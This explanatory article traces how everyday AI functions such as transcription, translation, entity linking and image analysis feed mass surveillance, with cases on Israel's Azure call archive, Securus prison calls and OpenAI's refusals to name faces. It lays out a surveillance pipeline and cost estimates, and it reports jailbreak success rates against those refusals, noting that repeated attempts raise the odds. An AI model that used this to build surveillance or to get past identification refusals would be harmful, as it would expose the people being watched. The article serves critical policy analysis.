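# How ordinary AI features enable mass surveillance

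## What mass surveillance needs and which AI functions supply it

Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of information about a whole population or group without individual suspicion. It draws on records that phones, bank cards and cameras produce in everyday life, and some states and their contractors now process these records with general-purpose AI models. Such models, including the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can transcribe speech, describe pictures, summarise documents, browse the web and write software. Office workers and programmers want these functions for ordinary work, and a security service can use most of them without modification.

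Targeted surveillance watches people whom an authority has singled out beforehand for a stated reason. This difference from mass surveillance matters legally because a judge can examine a stated suspicion. Emmerson (2014), in *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism*, a report to the UN General Assembly, observed that most states require someone to authorise a targeted tap, and that person can weigh the intrusion against its likely value in the individual case. Bulk access involves no individual case, so a court or parliament can only weigh the programme as a whole. Supporters answer that bulk access is valuable precisely because it can find people whom nobody yet suspects. Emmerson considered this argument circular. The European Court of Human Rights was more receptive in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. The United Kingdom* (2021), a challenge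 to British interception. It called bulk interception a valuable means of identifying new threats and considered what safeguards surrounded it.

Governments also dispute what counts as mass surveillance. The Pentagon holds that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, but it does not count the location and browsing records it buys from commercial brokers, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) explains. The definition above includes these purchases because the records cover people whom nobody suspects, and it applies however the buyer obtained them.

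### The stages

A surveillance operation that starts with raw data and ends with a knock on the door passes through some or all of six stages.

1. **Collecting data.** An agency taps cables, installs cameras, scrapes websites or buys records. Under a programme called SOMALGET, the US National Security Agency (NSA) stored virtually every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas for a rolling 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026).
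2. **Turning it into searchable text.** Nobody can search a sound recording for a topic until someone or something has written down the words. The same goes for video and photographs.
3. **Identifying people.** A voice, a face or a pseudonymous account gets a name.
4. **Linking records.** The technical term is entity linking: deciding that records in different documents or databases refer to the same person.
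5. **Drawing inferences.** From the linked file the agency concludes things that no record states, such as a person's politics or closest friends.
6. **Choosing whom to act against.** The agency ranks people or draws up a list. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in a January 2026 essay, quoted in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, that powerful AI might simply generate a list of everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who never said so explicitly.

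In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. The United Kingdom*, the European Court divided the process into four broader stages. An agency intercepts and stores communications, applies search terms such as an email address, has analysts examine the results, and then uses or shares what they find. No person looks at the material until the third stage. The British government argued that no meaningful interference with privacy happened before communications were selected for examination. The Court disagreed, holding that interference begins with collection and increases at later stages. The government's argument would be even weaker if a model summarised every stored call, because every call would then be examined, even if not by a person.

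### Which function serves which stage

The table pairs each general function with the stages it mainly serves.

| Function | Stage | Everyday use | Surveillance counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription and translation | Searchable text | Minutes of a meeting, subtitles for a film | Searchable transcripts of intercepted calls |
| Image understanding | Searchable text, identifying people | Describing a photograph to a blind user | Indexing camera footage, working out where someone took a picture |
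| Entity linking | Identifying people, linking records | Merging duplicate entries in a customer database | Joining one person's accounts, purchases and movements in a single file |
| Web browsing | Collecting data, identifying people | Comparing suppliers before a purchase | Gathering all public traces of each member of a group |
| Summarising and scoring text | Drawing inferences, choosing whom to act against | Sorting complaints by subject and urgency | Sorting posts by political loyalty and ranking their authors |
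| Writing software | All stages | Building a company's sales dashboard | Building a scraper, an interception platform or a case-file system |

Software has its own row because the model may never process the surveillance data. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help write an interception platform, and the intercepted material was analyzed elsewhere.

An AI agent can also combine web browsing and software writing. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, so it can run several stages in a row without a person handing over the results of each. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) argues that agents could therefore give an unskilled worker the abilities of a team of trained analysts. These include skills that normally require an expert, such as working out a writer's native language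 from their English.

### Direct transfer

A function transfers directly when changing only the input or the instruction is enough to make it serve surveillance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts the company had banned, describes a customer who gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25. Anthropic connects this customer with a commercial intelligence vendor called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. For each batch, the customer asked for each poster's demographic group, location and political leanings, with a confidence rating for every finding. A market researcher who wants to know which age groups complain about a shampoo sends Claude much the same request. The political version requires no new model training and no engineer.

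Other functions do not transfer to surveillance so easily. To identify a stranger, a face recognition system needs a database of named faces to compare against. Recognising a speaker by voice requires stored samples of known voices. A speech model that handles a dialect badly may need retraining on many hours of that dialect before its transcripts are worth searching. In these cases somebody controls scarce data that the system needs, such as passport photographs or speech recordings, and a law or a refusal can keep an operator from getting it. With direct transfer, the only data left to withhold is the surveillance data itself.

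Language models also make surveillance less dependent on shared identifiers. Intelligence platforms were already combining location, financial and social media data before language models, but they did so by matching identifiers such as a name or telephone number, as Just Security describes. A language model can connect two texts by their substance and style even when they share no identifier. It can also search by meaning. Just Security points out that a model asked who is organising a protest may return someone whose messages never contain the word "protest". This matters for American law because certain restrictions apply, and a log entry appears, when an analyst types in an American's name or email address, and a question about meaning contains neither.

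The answers may still be wrong. One study that Just Security cites found that five language models overestimated the probability of their own correctness by 20 to 60 per cent. Predictions are harder to check than descriptions, because if a model flags someone as a future attacker and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something prevented the attack. A careful agency would hold back for these reasons, but a government that wants to frighten its opponents may not care much about the innocent people on its list.

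### What watching people used to cost

Analysts' time was long the practical limit on surveillance. In the 1950s and 1960s, the FBI tracked alleged communists with wiretaps, opened mail, informants and paper index cards, all of which took hours of human work. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) describes these methods as archaic.

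*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) compares the costs of different methods of following a suspect's movements. It starts from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about police who had tracked a car for 28 days with a GPS device. The estimates count an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and add fuel and service fees.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
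|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250.00 | $250.00 | $168,000 |
| Five cars, one agent in each | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

A beeper cuts the number of agents needed from five to two, but those two must still sit in a car around the clock. GPS tracking takes only four agent-hours to fit and remove the device, which cost $200, plus a $40 monthly fee. Agents who buy the location from a phone company have no device to fit. Bankston and Soltani proposed a legal test based on these savings: if a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one or less, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the Constitution should restrain it. They conceded that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.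 The idea behind the test is stronger. High cost had protected people whom no statute protected, and that protection disappeared without any legislature voting on it.

The estimates leave out equipment and, more importantly here, the cost of reviewing the data afterwards. Leaving out review is acceptable for location tracking, but review accounts for most of the cost of monitoring conversations.

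Storage had stopped being the obstacle by then. Villasenor (2011), in *Recording Everything*, reckoned that one person's phone calls for a year fill about 3.3 gigabytes, at a time when a gigabyte of disk cost about five cents. His calculation has the form that serves for almost any estimate of this kind:

cost = volume × unit price

At five cents per gigabyte, storing 3.3 gigabytes costs about 17 cents per person per year, or about $2.5 million a year for the 15 million Syrians over the age of 14. Schneier on Security's *Evidence that the NSA Is Storing Voice Content, Not Just Metadata* reproduces a 2013 estimate by the computer engineer Brewster Kahle that cloud storage for all domestic US calls would cost about $27 million a year. Princeton CITP's *Twenty-First Century Wiretapping* observed that once storage is nearly free and analysts are expensive, the cheapest policy is to record everything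 and sort it out later.

Sorting the collected material used to limit mass surveillance. Villasenor notes that Libya under Gadhafi captured 30 to 40 million minutes of telephone conversation a month. That is at least 500,000 hours. If each listener worked the 2,600 hours a year that Bankston and Soltani assume for an FBI agent, hearing every call once would take 2,300 to 3,100 full-time listeners, not counting time for notes. Richer agencies had the same trouble. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that after Edward Snowden's disclosures of 2013, the NSA could point Congress to little more than one $8,500 donation to a Somali armed group. Ball, who worked on the original reporting, thinks the agency collected far more than it could analyse. Camera surveillance had a similar problem. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, says nobody wants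 to pay officers to stand watch where almost nothing ever happens.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, has given the two halves of this history separate names. In Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, surveillance means learning where people went, whom they talked to and what they bought, and spying means learning what they said. Computers made the former cheap for whole populations decades ago. Spying stayed small because someone had to listen. Schneier expects summarising models to remove that limit and to bring "mass spying", including spying backwards in time: an agency could ask who discussed a certain subject last month, or whether anyone told a given person to do what they did. (Emmerson and most other writers use "mass surveillance" for both halves.)

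The old limit was never absolute. Emmerson was already describing automated data mining of intercepted traffic in 2014, and keyword searches are older still. But a keyword search finds only the words the analyst thought of and leaves a person to read the many messages it returns, whereas a model can read the messages itself.

In the formula, the volume for transcription is hours of audio and the unit price is the charge per hour. For a language model, the volume is tokens, the word fragments by which developers bill, and the price is per million tokens. Transcribing a month of Libya's calls would cost at least $25 million at $50 an hour, but $250,000 if a machine did it for 50 cents an hour. The formula gives a lower bound because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the data, paying engineers and checking the results, and checking can require human analysts again. A system that wrongly flags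 1% of ten million people produces 100,000 false alarms, which somebody must either investigate or act on without checking.

### Where a developer can intervene

A company that makes a general-purpose model can act against surveillance at four points: the capability, the request, the account and the contract.

Acting on the capability means removing, weakening or withholding a function whatever the user's purpose. A developer might decline to offer face matching, or keep personal data out of the training material. Khlaaf and Myers West (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, recommend something close to the second. They argue that no available method reliably prevents commercial models from contributing to military intelligence and targeting, and that it may be necessary to insulate personal data and military systems from those models altogether. The drawback, as the table of functions shows, is that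 taking transcription away from a secret police force this way also takes it away from deaf users and court reporters.

A request-level safeguard checks each request as it arrives. Either the model refuses, or a classifier, a separate program that screens inputs and outputs, blocks the exchange. This avoids restricting ordinary users, and it works best when the purpose is clear from the request. Direct transfer is harder to catch because the request may look harmless. For example, someone at a university could also submit twenty-five posts and ask what opinions the people who wrote them hold.

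In account-level enforcement, the developer checks users' identities, watches for patterns across many requests and bans offenders. Someone who reviews a month of an account's activity may recognise that its operators are mass-producing dossiers, even if no single prompt would look suspicious. By then, however, the operators have had a month to produce them, and they can try to open new accounts.

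When the customer is a ministry or an army, its identity is seldom in doubt, and the developer controls use mainly through its usage policy, the published or contractual rules on what customers may do with a model. These rules are only as effective as their definitions and the developer's ability to detect breaches. The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over such rules in 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "any lawful use" of Claude.

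Much of this no longer applies with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer does not see users' requests or accounts, and a licence that forbids surveillance is hard to enforce against a security service. The developer must build any safeguards into the model before release, and others may still remove them with further training.

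### What counts as evidence

Agencies rarely say what they do with AI. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) relies on leaked documents, public statements and "cryptic procurement requests" to describe how British agencies use it. The European Court complained in *Big Brother Watch* that even the available information may use obscure terms that vary between states. Most of what is known comes from four kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead differently.

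Developers' reports are the best source on what a model did because they draw on its prompts and outputs, but developers cannot see what happens outside their platforms. Anthropic caught the S2T system at the pilot stage and found no evidence that it had moved on to later operations against real targets. It also could not independently confirm that those operations existed as others had described them. The company chose which cases to publish, and says it picked the most notable and novel ones over typical ones. Its attributions range from high to low confidence, which news coverage can easily omit. Outsiders cannot check the logs, and a company has some interest in appearing vigilant.

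Leaked documents can reveal more than public statements, but they cover only a particular moment, and some are advertising. In 2023, journalists at Forbidden Stories described an S2T product from a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. A brochure alone shows only what a vendor hoped to sell. This one became stronger evidence three years later, when Anthropic saw an account behaving much as the brochure described.

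Procurement records show that an agency paid for something, but they may not show whether anyone used it, or for what. Privacy International cites a Financial Times report that the British government contracted with Amazon Web Services in 2021 to host data for its intelligence agencies. The contract is good evidence of storage but provides little evidence of which models, if any, processed the data.

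Experiments show what is possible under conditions the researchers chose. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website and received substantive guidance for 33 of them. They had tested the prompts on ChatGPT while developing them, and they warn that the rate describes their set of prompts and not the model. The guidance also does not show that anyone has built such a system. Experiments on matching people to records usually report precision, the share of reported matches that are right, and recall, the share of true matches that the system finds. Both depend on the test data. If every person in the test has a match in the other database, precision will be higher than in a city where most people have none.

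## Speech transcription: Israel's archive of Palestinian phone calls

Speech recognition, which is used for dictation and automatic subtitles, turns speech into text. The Israeli army has used it on intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. In 2022, the army's signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, a rough equivalent of the American NSA, began storing recordings of those calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Journalists uncovered the programme through leaked Microsoft files and interviews with people from Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence, and Microsoft later confirmed part of their reporting.

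### From sound to searchable text

A speech recogniser cuts a recording into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice contains at each pitch. A neural network trained on recordings paired with transcripts converts these measurements into a numerical description of the sounds. Many systems, including Whisper, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in 2022, then write the text one word fragment at a time, choosing each fragment based on the sound and the words already written. The earlier words help when a passing lorry drowns out a syllable, because they narrow down what the speaker probably said. They can also lead the system to write plausible sentences when nobody is speaking.

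Engineers usually report accuracy as a word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

In OpenAI's own tests in 2022, Whisper's error rate was below 3% for English audiobooks and about 18% for English phone calls between friends and relatives. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but phone calls are still harder than audiobooks. A traditional phone line removes sound above roughly 3,400 hertz, including much of what distinguishes an "s" from an "f", and mobile networks compress what remains. Callers also interrupt each other, mumble and talk over traffic noise.

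Arabic phone calls are hard to transcribe partly because people talk to their families in dialects, which differ in vocabulary and grammar from the standard Arabic of newspapers and official documents. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an Israeli intelligence officer, complained in a 2024 lecture that existing language models could process only standard Arabic. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (March 2025) quotes him and a second source, who said that transcripts of everyday Arabic conversation hardly exist online. Dialects also lack a fixed spelling, so a speech recogniser may write the same word in several ways, and a search for one spelling will miss the others.

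Once the calls are transcribed, another model can translate them, in this case into Hebrew, and software can search them by keyword or by meaning. Searching by meaning, called semantic search, converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the search query in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.

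Keyword search can work even when a transcript has many errors. If each word has an independent 18% chance of being transcribed wrongly, a search will miss a caller who says a suspicious word three times only about 0.6% of the time, because all three instances must be wrong. Yet a ten-word sentence has only about a 14% chance of being entirely correct. In practice, errors cluster, because a system that can't recognize a dialect word will get it wrong every time. A poor transcript can therefore be good enough to pick one call out of millions but much too inaccurate to show what the caller meant.

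### From suspects to everyone

Israel controls the Palestinian telecommunications infrastructure and has long intercepted calls. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* reported in August 2025 that officers previously had to select a target before the unit recorded and stored that person's conversations. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, from the same joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it defined as suspects.

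Israeli intelligence began to want recordings of everyone in 2015, when young Palestinians, many of them unknown to the security services, carried out a wave of stabbings. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer responsible for the West Bank, later wrote that some attackers do not know a day beforehand what they are going to do, so traditional intelligence cannot find them. An officer who served under him described his approach as "tracking everyone, all the time". One system from this period, "noisy message", scans all text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and rates the risk of each by whether it contains suspicious words. Text messages were easier to start with because they need no transcription.

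Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in early 2021 and met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, near Seattle late that year. Accounts differ on what Nadella knew. Internal records of the meeting mention "sensitive workloads" but do not appear to mention phone calls. The Guardian saw a record in which Nadella suggested moving certain workloads first and gradually working towards 70% of the unit's data. Microsoft replied that he attended for ten minutes, that nobody discussed the content of the data, and that it is inaccurate to say he personally supported the project. Microsoft engineers seem to have known more. The leaked files suggest they understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files, and a source said that anyone told about full servers and audio files could work out the rest.

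The system began operating in 2022 and allowed Unit 8200 to store the calls of millions of people. Officers repeated the slogan "a million calls an hour". The unit typically kept calls for about a month, or longer when it chose to, so an officer who became interested in someone could listen to that person's calls from before anyone suspected them of anything. Schneier expected this kind of "spying backwards in time", although doing it to a single person requires only stored calls and someone to listen to them.

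According to files the Guardian obtained, by July 2025 the Israeli military was storing about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough to hold some 200 million hours of audio, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Dozens of army units buy Azure services, so it is unknown how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. In September 2025, the Guardian reported that, according to its sources, the store of intercepted calls had reached as much as 8,000 terabytes (quoted by the German research group Informationsstelle Militarisierung, 2025).

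The conversion from terabytes to hours implies that an hour of sound takes up 57.5 megabytes. At that rate, a million three-minute calls an hour would fill about 2,100 terabytes in a month. An archive of 8,000 terabytes would hold nearly four months of such calls, so either the unit kept many calls for longer than a month or the archive also contained other material. The slogan is in any case better read as an ambition, because a million calls an hour would make 24 million a day, while the Guardian describes "millions".

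Microsoft's help may have been more convenient than essential. Intelligence sources said the army's servers lacked the space and computing power for a whole population's calls, but one source familiar with the project said that buying servers would have cost significantly less than moving to Azure. Even at the 2011 disk price that Villasenor used, 11,500 terabytes of storage would cost $575,000. A secure data centre costs far more than its disks, but if Microsoft had refused in 2021, it would probably have delayed the archive rather than prevented it.

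Storing the calls in Europe also carried a legal risk. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry noted that French and German law required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that the Netherlands was working on similar legislation. The ministry warned that courts might order providers to restrict their services to Israel, but Unit 8200 still went ahead with storing the calls in Europe.

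Officers told the journalists that the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. It did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Three intelligence sources said the archive had helped plan airstrikes in Gaza, where officers preparing to bomb someone in a crowded area examined calls made by people nearby. One officer said that almost nobody in the West Bank was still "clean", and that when the army wanted to arrest someone there without a good enough reason, it searched the archive for an excuse.

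### What the army did with the recordings

The leaked files on the archive deal mainly with storage and security, and do not show that software transcribed every call. The evidence for automated analysis comes from officers who used the tools and from separate purchasing records.

For the Associated Press investigation *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) interviewed an intelligence officer who works with the systems. He said the army uses Azure to compile phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance, which it transcribes and translates. He uses Azure to search the text for terms and patterns, such as a conversation between two people in a 50-page document, or people giving each other directions. The army can then check the results against its own targeting systems, which help pinpoint locations.

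The purchasing records partly support him. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, from January 2025, breaks down the AI services that the Defence Ministry bought through Azure in the first year of the war. Translation made up about half of average monthly consumption and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. The ministry also bought speech-to-text conversion and automatic document analysis. Consumption in March 2024 was 64 times that of the month before the war. Mednick and colleagues instead used the week before the attack as their baseline and found that usage rose to nearly 200 times that level.

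Neither set of records shows what soldiers did with the tools, and an army at war translates many things besides intercepted calls. About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which are not connected to the internet. This makes operational use more likely but does not prove it. But two Unit 8200 sources said the Military Intelligence Directorate had bought Azure storage and AI services for gathering intelligence.

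Unit 8200 also uses small language models that transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew, classify it and make keyword searches efficient. Two sources told +972 Magazine that these models help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. A source described one model that picks out words indicating "troublemaking". The translations let West Bank commanders who know no Arabic read raw intelligence sooner, without going through the unit's language centres, and the commanders use it to choose suspects for arrest. One source said that sometimes a division commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month in his area".

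The army also wanted a much larger model. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it set up a team to adapt such systems for military use. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or to let the unit install it on an internal, offline system. But in August 2023 the army began buying the same model, GPT-4, through Azure, the cloud platform of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. OpenAI's terms prohibited "military and warfare" uses until the company removed the clause in January 2024. OpenAI says it has no partnership with the Israeli military.

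Unit 8200 also trained its own language model. According to one source, it used 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance of Palestinians. At 150 words a minute, that is about 11 million hours of speech. At a million three-minute calls an hour, the archive would collect that much within ten days. A security source said that even a conversation in which someone tells a friend to come outside the school, which has no intelligence value, is "gold" for training. Dialect recordings are scarce for ordinary developers, but Unit 8200 could intercept as many as it needed. The expertise came from reservists at private technology companies, whom the unit began recruiting after October 2023.

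Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the large model exists. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the unit has used it since. Officers hoped to ask it questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company whose employees worked on the project as reservists, said an officer could use such a system to find out whether two people had ever met. Officers can rarely learn this from recordings alone, since the evidence may be scattered over years of calls. Identifying the speakers is easier, because intercepted calls in the army's profiles come with names and numbers. An interception platform in Mali, however, also included voice identification across SIM cards.

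### What transcribing every call would cost

OpenAI introduced a paid, hosted version of Whisper in 2023 at 0.6 cents a minute, or 36 cents an hour, and in 2025 offered a smaller transcription model at about half that. These public prices allow a rough estimate for the unit's slogan. A million calls of three minutes each make 50,000 hours of audio:

50,000 hours × $0.36 = $18,000 for each hour of calls

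$18,000 × 8,760 hours in a year = about $158 million a year

The cheaper model would bring this down to about $79 million. A year of such calls is 438 million hours of audio, which would cost $21.9 billion if people listened to it at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani assumed. The agency would need about 168,000 listeners, each working the 2,600 hours a year that the same estimate assumes.

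An agency can avoid the public price by running an open-weight model itself. If a rented processor costs $2 an hour and transcribes 100 hours of speech in that time, five hundred of them could keep up with a million calls an hour for about $8.8 million a year. Translation, storage and staff would add to the bill, and lower call volume at night would reduce it.

The gap between these estimates matters for working out what the army did. The Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, a longer version of the AP investigation, describes a three-year contract between Microsoft and the Defence Ministry worth $133 million, or about $44 million a year. Even with a bulk discount, that is unlikely to cover transcribing a million calls an hour at commercial prices. More likely, the unit either transcribed everything with its own small models or transcribed only the calls it had some reason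 to examine and kept the rest as audio.

### Invented text and wrong translations

OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can insert sentences that nobody spoke, including racial commentary and violent rhetoric. This is dangerous in a doctor's notes or a court record, and more so in an intercepted call, where the next program searches the transcript for threats. If one call in a hundred contained an invented sentence, a million calls an hour would produce 10,000 such transcripts, and a search for violent language would rank the most violent of them at the top. The AP did not establish which OpenAI models the Israeli army used, so nobody has shown that sentences invented by Whisper entered its files.

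Mednick and colleagues report that an intelligence officer told the AP that faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew had led to some targeting mistakes he had witnessed. In another case, he said, the system wrongly identified a list of high school students as potential militants. The army says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. But someone reading a person's profile has to take an extra step to hear the original recording, and readers who don't know Arabic well are the least able to notice a translation error.

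Ran Heilbrunn, a writer and critic in Israel's security debate, explained the failure of October 2023 by arguing that Unit 8200 had come to treat speech-to-text programs and Google Search as a substitute for knowing Arabic (quoted in Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). If he was right, automatic transcription gave the unit a reason to employ fewer Arabic speakers, which left fewer people who could catch its mistakes.

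Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that they worried less about the models' accuracy than about the number of arrests the models made possible in the West Bank. Israel can hold Palestinians there in administrative detention for six months at a time, without charge or trial and on undisclosed evidence, and several sources said a vague suspicion was often enough. Detainees may never learn that a transcript exists, so an error in it is less likely to come to light than it would be if a court tested the evidence.

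### Microsoft's inquiry and the suspension

Microsoft first reviewed its work for the Israeli military in response to employee protests and earlier press reports. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that other providers supply the ministry's government cloud.

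When the investigation into the phone archive appeared on 6 August, Microsoft said it had never known that its services were used to surveil civilians or collect their calls. It described its work with Unit 8200 as cybersecurity. The army first said that it acted within international law and that its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

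Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry out a second review. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This is hard to reconcile with the army's blanket denial. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions for cloud storage and AI services but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

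The reviewers never opened the ministry's files. Microsoft says it respects customers' privacy, so they relied on the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. From these they could tell that the ministry was using storage and AI services, but not whether the files contained Palestinians' phone calls. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain. Microsoft's standard terms already banned mass surveillance, but the company enforced the ban only after insiders had talked to reporters. Yet it already had the billing records and correspondence that persuaded it in September. A company that looked for unusual combinations of storage and transcription could find such cases earlier without reading anyone's data.

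Unit 8200 had probably moved the calls by then. The Guardian's sources said that it moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, seven weeks before the suspension, and apparently planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Berger reports that military officials told Israeli news outlets they had backed up the data in advance and that the suspension had done no operational damage. The officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but their account fits the sources' timeline.

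Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, left the factual findings unchanged and cited public reporting that the data was bound for a competing cloud. The company promised stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, and periodic reviews when a project or the political situation changes. It would also examine how it manages security clearances outside the United States, where an employee with another state's clearance may know about a project and be unable to tell headquarters. Microsoft also gave employees a channel for anonymous reports. It continues to supply the ministry with Azure AI services, including language translation. The OECD's *Microsoft Fires Israel Head Over AI-Enabled Surveillance and Military Targeting in Gaza* (2026), a machine-written digest of press coverage, says the company dismissed its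 head in Israel and several executives, but Microsoft's summary mentions no dismissals.

Berger sees the suspension as proof that a private company can restrain state surveillance where courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to the security services. He also expects agencies to avoid foreign providers if such cut-offs become common. The movement of the archive suggests that contracts have a more immediate limit. A contract can end one company's participation, but the customer keeps its data and can look for another supplier. The same applies to the terms by which Anthropic later tried to bind the US military. A suspension would do more if the other large cloud companies refused the same work, or if a government with authority over the data centre stopped the transfer.

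### Prison calls in the United States

Securus Technologies, which provides phone services to American prisons, also began using its call recordings to train AI tools in 2023, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*. It developed one model from seven years of calls in Texas prisons, and has tested a broader one for about a year at places it will not name. The system can also analyse video calls, text messages and emails, and it passes suspicious material to human agents. Scripps News quotes the company's president, Kevin Elder, as claiming that it could detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated".

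American inmates differ from Palestinians in legal status because police or courts have put them in custody for individual reasons. But the software also monitors the relatives and friends who talk to them, who are not in custody. Like Unit 8200, Securus did not need an AI developer to supply recordings of the speech it wanted to monitor. It already carried the calls, and people who wanted to speak to someone in prison had little choice but to be recorded.

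## Naming people and places in photographs

The calls in the Israeli archive came with phone numbers, so the army usually knew who was speaking. A photograph of a stranger has no such identifier, but software can help identify the person in two ways. Face recognition measures the face and looks for similar measurements in a database of named people. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, can instead use other clues in the picture, such as a name badge, a school uniform or a species of palm. It can also use such clues to work out where someone took the picture, and an address often leads to a name.

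OpenAI trained its first public model with image input to refuse to name people from their faces. It set no comparable restriction on naming places, and by 2025 its models could work out, to within a few hundred metres, where some ordinary photographs were taken.

### How face recognition finds a name

A face recognition program first finds the face in the picture, then turns and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network converts the result into a vector, which is a list of numbers. FaceNet, which Google researchers published in 2015, used 128 numbers. Engineers train the network on many pictures of the same people until vectors from pictures of one person are close together and vectors from pictures of different people are far apart. To identify a stranger, the program measures the distance from the new vector to every vector in the database and returns those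 closer than a set threshold.

Unlocking a phone takes one such comparison. Searching a database takes as many as there are photographs in it, and each is another chance of a mistake:

expected false matches = photographs in the database × chance that two different people match

If each of 250 million photographs had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, a search would return 250 wrong people on average. At one in a billion, it would return an average of one wrong person in every four searches. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. If the person being searched for isn't in the database, any match is wrong.

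A chatbot names people from what it learned in training, rather than by searching a database of faces. GPT-4 could name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because its training data contained many pictures of him, as The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* explains. It could not name people who rarely appear online. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, and PimEyes, which sells them to the public, built their products to identify those people.

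### OpenAI's refusal to name faces

Before releasing GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, OpenAI tested it on pictures of celebrities, members of Congress, and OpenAI employees, who stood in for private individuals. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), training made the model refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone and reduced its accuracy to 0%. The model was also meant to refuse when a user uploaded two pictures and asked whether they showed the same person. This second rule matters more for surveillance, because if a chatbot reliably answered that question, someone could use it as a slow face search by comparing a picture of an unknown person with each picture in a folder of named photographs.

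The refusals became harder to get around. OpenAI (2025) reported that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini refused every plain request in its tests. When testers wrote prompts designed to get around the refusal, o3 still refused 95% of the time and o4-mini 88%, compared with 77% for the older o1. These are good rates for a single attempt, but a user can try again. If each attempt on o4-mini had an independent 12% chance of success, a user who tried five times would have about a 47% chance of getting at least one name, although it might be wrong.

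Newer published results include less about faces. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has image tests for hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but none for identifying people. OpenAI may well have kept the rule, but outsiders can't tell from these tests how well it works. Its October 2025 usage policy separately bans face recognition databases built without consent, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. Anthropic has had a similar rule, and in instructions published in 2024 it told Claude to behave as if it were "completely face blind", even with famous people. Neither company's rule affects a police force that buys a dedicated face recognition system.

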